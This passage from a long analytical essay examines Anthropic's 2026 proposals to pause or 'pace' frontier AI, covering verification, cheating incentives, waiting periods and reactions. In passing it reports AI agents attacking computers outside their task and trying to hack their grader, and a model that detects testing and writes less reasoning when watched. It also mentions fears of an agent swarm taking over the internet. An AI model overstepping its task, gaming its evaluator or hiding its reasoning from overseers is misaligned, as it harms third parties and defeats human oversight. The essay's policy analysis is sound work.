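Jack Clark wrote the post with Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. They thought slowing AI development to gain time would "likely be a good thing" if the world could do it effectively. But if a slowdown only let the least cautious developers catch up, it could leave everyone less safe. The Institute would therefore help build systems for checking that developers around the world had slowed or stopped, and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. "If such systems existed," they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

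This is only a forecast, so Anthropic could act differently without breaking its word. Anthropic does make commitments when it chooses to, as Amodei did on embedded evaluators in September.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy a month after the post. Neither of the revised policy's two delay clauses is about a joint pause, but the one that applies when Anthropic is far ahead might still oblige it to wait if all its rivals stopped. That clause requires evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, which a verified pause by every rival could supply. For less capable models, Anthropic would have only the forecast to rely on.

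The phrase "slow down or temporarily pause" is also vague. A company that cut its training budget by a tenth would have slowed down. Anthropic presumably means that it would match whatever its rivals did, but read literally, the phrase would allow it to respond to a complete stop with a mild slowdown. "Temporarily" rules out an indefinite halt, but Anthropic did not say how long a pause would last.

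Anthropic also did not name the developers that would have to join. It wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind obviously count. Chinese developers probably do too, but by Amodei's figures they can be as much as 6 to 12 months behind, and people could disagree about whether that is "near" the frontier. The list matters because any company on it could give Anthropic a reason not to stop. If there were five companies, and each independently had a 90% chance of joining and keeping its word, the chance that all five would do so is 59%.

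The American companies' positions have moved closer together. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact based on human control of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios report. Neither the proposal nor the endorsement is a promise to stop if the others do.

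The hardest condition to meet is that the verification systems exist. Anthropic set no standard for them, so it would decide for itself whether they were good enough. In the summer it endorsed an open letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

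### What would the companies have to agree on?

Anthropic said a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what would lift it and who adjudicates, but it didn't propose any of these. Its own data show why a trigger is hard to define.

An obvious trigger for a pause would be AI coming close to building its successor without human help. To measure one part of this, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Mythos Preview, the best model in the test in April 2026, won 64% of the time. On 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. A pause triggered at 50% would have started on the first sample but not the second.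 A company that wanted to keep training could choose a sample that kept the score below the trigger, and its own model would judge the results.

Independent tests avoid that problem, but they can't show that a model has crossed a threshold above the range they measure. METR, an outside organisation, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. It found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

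Anthropic wanted a pause to give alignment research and "societal structures" time to catch up, but it didn't explain how anyone would know when they had caught up. Development could resume when new models pass safety tests, but those tests are becoming less reliable, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. About half the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could detect that it was being tested. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If the industry had paused until its models passed such tests, the companies could now be arguing about whether passing showed that a model was safe.

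Altman and Brockman's proposal would require each laboratory to prove its safeguards before its models crossed the next threshold. This one rule sets both when a pause starts and what would end it. The structure is sensible, but someone would still have to judge whether the proof was adequate.

According to the Los Angeles Times, rival laboratories would probably do at least the checking. They have the expertise, but they would see one another's trade secrets, and a company that wanted to resume training could gain by falsely accusing a rival. Companies are already wary of neutral visitors. Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories promised embedded evaluators the same kind of full access employees have but haven't provided it, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. It would be harder for them to admit a competitor, and even harder to admit an inspector from a rival government.

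### Why is a training run harder to find than a missile silo?

A missile silo is large, fixed in place and built for one purpose, so a satellite photograph settles most disputes about it. A frontier data centre is also large and easy to photograph, but a photograph doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Companies would presumably keep serving customers during a pause, so busy chips and a high electricity bill wouldn't prove that a company was still training new models.

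Anthropic wrote that the inputs to training are "general-purpose". It also wrote that detecting a violation is much harder for AI than for other technologies, and that verifying that everyone has stopped is a higher standard than detection.

Smaller runs are harder to find because they don't need a special building. If a chip can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a thousand chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about 29 days. Ten thousand chips would take the same time to reach 10²⁵, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips could hide the smaller run among its ordinary work, and perhaps the larger one too.

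Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. A single banned missile was evidence of a violation. Chips would still be legal under a pause on training, so inspectors would have to monitor how companies used them.

People have been proposing this for years. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, summarised a 2023 debate among people who thought AI was dangerous. They broadly agreed that governments would have to monitor high-performance chips at home and ban their export to countries that stayed out. Inspectors who knew how many chips a company had could ask it for records of what each one had done. They would also need a way to check that the records were genuine, ideally without seeing customers' data or the model's weights, which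 a rival could use to copy the model.

Even good monitoring of large training runs would miss much of the work that goes into a new model. Alexander reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for training their next big model anyway. A company could therefore join a six-month pause, spend it preparing and lose almost nothing.

AI agents have since made some of this preparation cheap. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But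 companies could also use agents for small experiments on making models more capable, and no inspector would notice projects that small among a company's ordinary work. If a pause covered only large training runs, companies could save up such improvements and use them all when it ended.

### How likely does detection have to be?

Verification can be imperfect as long as anyone who cheats should expect to lose more than they gain. A small example with invented payoffs shows how reliable it has to be.

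Suppose two companies agree to pause. If both keep the agreement, each gets a payoff of 4. If one trains in secret and the other never finds out, the cheater gets 5. If the other does find out, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1. Let *p* be the probability of detection. On average, a cheater gets 5(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 5 − 4*p*. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 4 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must be at least 25%.

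The answer depends heavily on the payoffs. In the table, honest companies still get 4 each.

| Situation | Payoff for undetected cheating | Payoff if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| A secret lead is worth much more | 9 | 1 | 62.5% |
| The company minds a renewed race less | 5 | 3 | 50% |

Anthropic's warning that whoever continues "could inherit the lead" suggests that the second row may be closer to reality. The third row describes a company that thinks the dangers of racing are exaggerated. A company that would get 4 or more from a renewed race would have no reason to pause, even if detection were certain.

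False alarms also raise the probability of detection needed to deter cheating. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival wrongly concludes that an honest company has cheated, and resumes its own training. The honest company's average payoff drops to 3.4, and the probability of detection has to reach 40% to make cheating unattractive. So an inspection system that produces too many false alarms can be almost as bad as one that misses violations.

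The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because inspectors get more than one chance. A 5% chance of catching a cheat each month gives them about a 26% chance over six months. But a cheat caught in the sixth month has already done six months of secret training, and may well be better off than the example assumes.

Anthropic wrote that each party must be able to verify that the others "have actually stopped". This seems to require near certainty, which may be more than a workable agreement needs. The company's position would be much clearer if it said what chance of undetected cheating it could accept. It would probably accept a higher chance for a two-month pause than for a two-year one, because less can go wrong in two months.

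### Who would stop first?

Good detection can keep companies from leaving a pause, but it doesn't get them to start one. In the example, a company does best by pausing if it expects its rival to pause, but has no reason to stop if it expects its rival to keep racing. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can continue training indefinitely without breaking their promises.

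They could solve this by agreeing on a date to stop. The promise would then depend on whether the others had signed up, which is easy to check, and the inspectors would start work on the agreed day. Anthropic's June statement sets no such date. Geoffrey Irving's doubts about acting on ambiguous evidence apply here too.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the Chinese government seemed set on racing regardless, development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement will probably be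 necessary.

Lifland's plan begins to use up the American lead before anyone knows whether China will agree. Anthropic's plan avoids this, but it may take too long. The company wrote that earlier verification regimes took decades to build, and that "We don't have that long." If verification for AI took even five years, Anthropic's condition would probably be met only after the period the company is most worried about. People who want a joint pause soon therefore have to accept rougher checks at first, such as counting chips and letting outsiders talk to staff, and improve them during the pause.

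### Was the June post a call for a pause?

The critics who say it wasn't are right, though much of the press reported that it was. Marcus thought Anthropic wanted people to talk about an "option" it didn't plan to take and probably never would. He called the post a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" with perfect timing for the company's listing. Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May and filed confidentially to go public in the week of the post, according to Quartz.

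The timing is suspicious but hard to interpret. Investors may be impressed by a company that claims its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, but they would be less pleased if they thought the company might really stop development. Marcus could reply that hardly any investors believed it would stop.

He is right that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the statement, but that is true of any conditional promise, even a sincere one, until someone meets the condition. A better test is how much work Anthropic puts into meeting the condition. Besides the research on verification, the company said it would organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and publish the results. The Institute also works on other subjects, such as the economic scenarios that Amodei linked to in September, so the publications relevant to this test are those that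 would help someone check whether a laboratory has stopped training.

More broadly, ControlAI accused Anthropic and OpenAI of making deliberately vague statements so that people worried about AI and people excited about it can both feel reassured. In a post published within about a week of Anthropic's, OpenAI suggested an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development "when needed", and restated its aim of building an automated AI researcher.

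ControlAI's best evidence is Clark's appearance on CNN after the post came out. When Anderson Cooper asked whether Anthropic wanted the whole industry to slow down or pause, Clark began his answer with "We're going to keep building it." He also told CNN that the car they were driving had a gas pedal and no brake, and that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option". The two remarks are compatible, because Anthropic can want the option to stop and still keep building. They make it clear that Anthropic wasn't offering to stop in June.

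ControlAI exaggerated when it said that Anthropic was "unequivocally stating" its pursuit of recursive self-improvement in the post. The subtitle, "Our progress toward recursive self-improvement", gives the charge some support, but Anthropic also wrote that full self-improvement wasn't inevitable and that it could increase the risk of humans losing control.

ControlAI predicted that Amodei might now speak out less against people calling for a pause, and that the companies would change little in practice. Less than six months later, Amodei called pausing "infeasible and undesirable", which counts against the first prediction. The second looks more accurate, although Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run is at least a small change.

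The Future of Life Institute responded most warmly to the post. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI companies were recognising "both publicly and privately" that a pause or slowdown in some kinds of development was crucial, and that this should give everyone hope. He offered to work with anyone who agreed. His description was generous to Anthropic, which had said only that the option would be good to have. But welcoming a small step makes sense for a group that wants companies to go further.

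The Internet Governance Project, a research group that has worked on global digital policy for two decades, thought the idea unworkable. It argued that every government and every firm in the computer industry would have to comply, but that rival states wouldn't trust one another enough to stop, or let foreigners inspect their most advanced hardware and software. Each state would have a strong incentive to cheat, and nobody could force a large country to comply even after catching it. The group also argued that an effective pause would require surveillance and control of computing throughout the world.

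Some of these claims are too strong. Anthropic's condition covers only developers at or near the frontier, because most computer firms couldn't train a frontier model. A longer pause would have to cover more firms as chips and methods improved. Enforcement doesn't always require force either. In the two-company example, the only punishment for cheating is that the other company resumes training, which is enough if both would much rather pause than race.

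The group's better point is that countries may not feel that way. It once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what such a body should do but couldn't get rival states to commit to it. If governments see AI mainly as a military and economic advantage, they will value racing highly, and better detection won't persuade them to stop. The group itself rejects the claim that recursive self-improvement leads to an all-powerful AI, so it has little reason to think a pause is worth the trouble. A government that agreed with the group would be in the same position as the company in the third row of the table, or a worse one.

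Anthropic's own argument has the same gap. The Council on Foreign Relations described Anthropic's proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control", and arms control requires governments that want it. Clark pointed out that bitter rivals had managed to limit nuclear weapons, but they did so when both sides feared those weapons. A similar agreement on AI would therefore require persuading Washington and Beijing that AI is dangerous enough to limit, as well as research on verification.

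### Scott Alexander's request

Alexander wants companies to say whether they would support a pause that included everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, from March 2026, he accepted that there were good objections to a pause that people should debate. But he complained that the debate had mostly failed to get beyond people "falsely claiming that a pause has to be unilateral".

In December 2026, after the second essay on pacing, Mowshowitz asked Amodei to clarify his position on an indefinite pause. If Amodei believes a pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined, and only then, Mowshowitz wants him to say so. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even then, and in that case wants him to say that his other objections are enough on their own.

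Mowshowitz is right that the November essay doesn't answer the question directly. But two of Amodei's three objections are that AI has benefits and that he believes it can be built safely. Both would still apply if everyone joined, so the most natural guess is that he would say no to an indefinite pause.

Anthropic's June post gives a better answer about a temporary pause. In it, the company said that an effective slowdown would probably be good and that it expected to join a verified one. This is consistent with Amodei's November statement if he was rejecting only a long or indefinite halt. But he wrote "pausing" without any such limit, and he didn't mention the June forecast in that passage. A rival deciding whether to prepare for a joint pause could reasonably wonder which statement Anthropic would act on. The June statement is the better guide to company policy, but Amodei would have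 a large say in any decision to stop.

In Mowshowitz's wording, "all relevant parties" could mean the four or five leading companies, the United States and China, or every country with enough chips. Amodei could reasonably support a three-month pause by the first group and reject a thirty-year pause by the last. It would be more useful to ask him whether Anthropic would stop all its large training runs for six months, from a fixed date, if OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the leading Chinese developers agreed to do the same and let inspectors account for their chips. He could answer yes or no even before the inspection system existed.

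## How does the slowdown Anthropic now proposes differ from a pause?

In a pause, companies stop training more capable models until some condition is met. Under what Anthropic calls pacing, they keep training them but spend more time on safety and wait a few weeks or months before letting each new model help build the next. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for the means to control the pace of development. Dario Amodei described what pacing might involve in two essays that autumn.

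### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research themselves. They wrote that the leading companies believed they were close to automating this research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, so the signatories wanted a way for all of them to slow down together.

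Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They did not say what would justify a slowdown, how large it should be or who would decide, and they did not mention extinction. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was skilful, because people could sign even if they believed it was too early to intervene. Fortune (2026) called the wording "careful and slightly vague" and suggested that the political climate might explain it. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few clear rules.

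The 2023 open letter had put the pause before the tools for monitoring it. The employees put the tools first, so a chief executive could sign without changing any of his company's plans.

Anthropic endorsed the letter on X the same day, writing that its June research on recursive self-improvement "points to the need for tools" of this kind. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* also quotes OpenAI, which expected the world to need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Both companies supported preparing for a slowdown, but neither agreed to start one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a comment added to his signature, saying he wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

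One can even support the letter and hope for faster AI. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that the United States should prepare now, using measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. But they also thought that with the right preparation AI might safely advance faster than it does today.

### Why Amodei wanted to slow down in September

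Amodei went beyond the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted companies to slow capability growth now. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, contrasts this with Amodei's position in January, when he thought slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on.

Amodei said two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet and do hundreds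 of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

On its own, the Hugging Face incident is mainly an argument for more secure test environments. Combined with the first development, it becomes an argument for slowing down, because companies may not have time to fix such problems before more capable models arrive.

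Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models without halting training or technical progress. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wanted companies to do with the time: run their operations more reliably, work on alignment, test models more thoroughly, and study what happens inside them. Amodei says researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of models' inner workings.

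"Adequate time" is hard to check because an inspector would have to know how fast a company would have gone without pacing itself. During a pause, the inspector can at least ask whether a training run has stopped. Amodei warned that progress would "still seem fast", so Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay did not contradict him. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Her answer is fair, but a company that had not slowed down could give the same one.

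### The three steps

The first step is for every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and promised the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, including during training, and would report incidents. This step would not by itself slow any company down, but Amodei considers it the key to verifying any promise about pace.

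Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator invited in by Anthropic has no such power. This is a good criticism of the voluntary version, but Amodei also called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies.

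In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The main obstacle is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from collaborating, for example on joint safety tests, even when the benefits are clear.

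AI companies run a greater antitrust risk by agreeing on how fast to develop AI than by testing models together. An article in Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as the sharpest form of the antitrust problem. A shared speed limit raises much the same problem, since the companies would still be agreeing to do less than they could. Amodei therefore suggested that the US government might issue antitrust waivers. He also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards before legislation passed, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly.

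The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons at the bottom to a full pause at the top. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's model for it is SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei mentioned a global pause only briefly and called such an agreement "unlikely".

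In September he treated a worldwide pause as the most ambitious of several possible agreements. That is consistent with his November remark that pausing is "infeasible", but less consistent with "undesirable", since it would be odd to present an undesirable agreement as the most ambitious option.

A limit on how fast AI improves may not be much easier to verify than a pause because, as The New Indian Express notes, nobody can count a rate of improvement the way they can count missiles with satellites.

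Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead over China as large as possible, so they have room to slow down. He would restrict exports of advanced chips, protect models from theft, and crack down on unauthorised distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's model). The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking America to slow down and widen its lead at once. The two aims are compatible if these measures slow China more than America slows itself, but the measures give China little reason to cooperate.

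The newspaper supports its criticism with a mathematical model of a two-player race, from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four cases, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting once it believes that a catastrophe would do it more harm, but cutting its supply of chips does not make it stop. Amodei could accept all this and still want export controls, because they limit what China can do even if they don't change what it wants. But the model suggests that he should have given more space to persuading Beijing of the danger. By the newspaper's count, he wrote three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about incidents.

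### Five principles for a law

In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned from agreements between companies to legislation. Legislation should also reduce the antitrust problem, because a company that slows down to obey a law isn't making a deal with its rivals.

He proposed five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including before each frontier training run. The government or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block their release. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The fifth principle is pacing frontier development itself.

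Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it could have prevented with reasonable care.

Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but worries that they are too weak. He argues that a company determined to game a risk report, including Anthropic, could probably do so. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one. Company tests have a similar weakness, because all the major laboratories already run them and still release their models.

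The first three principles would delay a model only if the company hadn't finished the required work or somebody found a problem. The speed limit would apply even when every test went well, so it is the most distinctive part of the plan.

### How the waiting period would work

Amodei described recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end is routine work, such as writing code to filter data, for which companies have used AI for years. At the other is full self-improvement, in which no human intervenes or even understands the process. He wanted a clear line between them and suggested a waiting period as a promising way to draw it.

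Under the law Amodei proposes, a company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan.

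Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version of the wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, so researchers can immediately use the new model to look for security holes or study alignment. The exemption makes sense because the wait is meant to let safety catch up, but Anthropic decides which kind of research it is doing, and the boundary is unclear. For example, finding a better way for one model to supervise another is safety research, but it might also help a company train a more capable model.

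Almost all other work can continue during the wait. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving its models with the help of older ones, and the company can train its next model. A pause would stop that work too.

The best argument for the wait is that its effect grows as AI development speeds up. If a new generation takes six months to build, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to the time. If AI could build one in two weeks, the same wait would double the time. Even if AI could design and train its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

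A company could weaken the limit by improving its models in small steps, so that no new model is "significantly" better than the one before. To count these small improvements together, the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that triggered a wait.

### How much time would the waits gain?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the proposed slowdown is far too small (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He had already compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he decided he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50.

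He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where it can no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, or less than three months. On the same assumptions, the legal wait that Amodei recommends, 60 to 90 days per generation, would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months.

For six generations, these figures are maximums, because Häggström assumes that no progress happens during a wait and that Anthropic doesn't save up improvements to use as soon as the wait ends. But people and older models would keep working. Suppose the new model would let researchers work 1.25 times as fast as they can with the old one. The work they do in 14 days with the old model would take 14 ÷ 1.25 = 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by only 2.8 days. If the new model would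 double their speed, the delay would be seven days.

The calculation also assumes that the wait does not overlap with any delay that would have happened anyway. If Anthropic would have spent ten days testing a new model before using it for research, a 14-day wait adds only four days.

The table shows the total delay in days over six generations. Each row changes one assumption.

| What happens during each wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
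|---|---|---|---|
| All progress stops | 84 | 360 | 540 |
| All progress stops, but ten days of testing would have happened anyway | 24 | 300 | 480 |
| Research continues; the new model would have doubled its speed | 42 | 180 | 270 |
| Research continues; the new model would have made it 1.25 times as fast | 17 | 72 | 108 |

The bottom row is probably closest to the present. According to Freedom Bunker, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help might account for 80% of the speedup. That gain built up over several models, so a single new model probably doesn't double the speed of research, though one might later if models take over most of the work.

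So Anthropic's 14 days would gain very little time on any of these assumptions. The legal wait could provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September, but only if research nearly stopped each time. All the estimates would be lower if fewer than six generations were left, and Häggström thinks six may be a gross overestimate. The 84-day estimate also depends on no other company getting to the dangerous point first. If only Anthropic waits, a rival could still build the dangerous model as early as it would have anyway.

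By Amodei's estimate, the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the law really delayed American companies by 12 to 18 months, China could catch up unless it slowed down too. If older models kept most of the research going, the companies would lose only about two and a half to three and a half months, but safety work would gain no more time than that. A longer delay would give safety work more time but use up more of the American lead, which is why the third of Amodei's September steps matters so much. He could reply that safety researchers would have the new model from the first day, so even a short delay would give them a head start.

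Häggström also objects on moral grounds that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer wait without guarantees from OpenAI and others. Amodei's description of the 14 days as an experiment and "a first small step" serves as a reply. He could add that waiting 90 days might erase Anthropic's whole lead, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

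That defence is weaker if a new model would make research 1.25 times as fast, because a 60-day wait would then set Anthropic back about 12 days per generation, much less than the six weeks by which it postponed its next pretraining run. Anthropic could probably accept a longer wait on its own, at least for the next model or two.

### Who agreed, and to what?

The heads of Anthropic's main American rivals welcomed the September essay within two days. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote that Amodei was right and reshared one of his own 2023 posts, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" but that "the details need working through", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario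 Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported.

Of the three, only Altman promised to do anything, and he promised only the first step, which doesn't slow anyone down. Their support is still useful, because they would find it awkward to oppose a law based on a plan they had praised.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead told the laboratories to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei, however, wrote in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

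President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted America to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that Amodei shouldn't be in charge of Anthropic if he really thinks such AI might wipe out the human race, Freedom Bunker reported.

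Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. That is plausible if China also slows down or the export controls work, but he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" would arise if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. In November he added that the United States has other ways of restraining China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says.

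In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto concluded from Trump's and China's reactions that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen. The White House was less hostile to the rest of the plan. According to Amodei, its later Accord on Super Intelligence recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to embedded evaluators.

The Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial said Amodei's true aim was to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", and to shut China out of global AI governance. It also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

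Amodei says he wants to hold back Chinese AI, as the editorial claimed, but the editorial was wrong about governance, because his third step is to seek agreements with China. In November he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but repeated that the United States should not loosen its export controls. A government that reads his essays as Global Times did may see little point in negotiating.

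### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to the November plan because he thought regulation designed for laboratories with "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and keep everyone else out. He also thought Amodei had said a lot about aligning AI but had not addressed how to align the officials who could switch it off. The commentator Ed Dowd had similarly complained in September that open-source rivals would have to meet the big companies' standards.

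Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

The objection is strongest against compulsory assessments, tests and evaluators. Each has a fixed cost that a company worth $2 trillion can pay more easily than a new company can. But the rules are meant for frontier companies, and a company that can afford a frontier training run can also afford to comply. Le Pogam's fear would be more realistic if Congress set the threshold too low or never raised it as computing became cheaper.

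The waiting period would probably weaken the leading company's position rather than protect it. If it applied only to models that were significantly better than any other company's, the leader would have to wait while its followers caught up. If it applied whenever a company significantly improved on its own last model, every frontier company would wait equally often, and smaller companies behind the frontier would still be exempt. One critic on X accused Amodei of wanting the speed limit because Anthropic was behind and needed its competitors to wait. The same rule can't both hold back the leader and protect it, although Anthropic might like it for either reason at different times.

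Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer, because Amodei wants an agency to be able to lengthen the wait substantially, and it could misuse that power against a company the government disliked. Congress could reduce the danger by setting a maximum wait or letting companies appeal to a court.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei's motives matter less than his position. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race. He thought Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest couldn't be reconciled, so the industry couldn't be left to restrain itself. As evidence, he pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. A delay would have left Anthropic with less money for computing power and less pressure from shareholders to grow, though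 it wouldn't by itself have made any model safer.

Amodei anticipated some of this in September, when he wrote that Anthropic supports well-considered regulation even when people accuse it of regulatory capture, the term for an industry's control over its own regulators. His November proposals also move much closer to Karpf's position, because they would let outsiders block a model even if Anthropic objected. But the proposals Amodei can carry out without Congress are still the ones Karpf distrusts, since Anthropic chose how long it would wait and can change that at any time.

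## What has Anthropic held back or delayed in practice?

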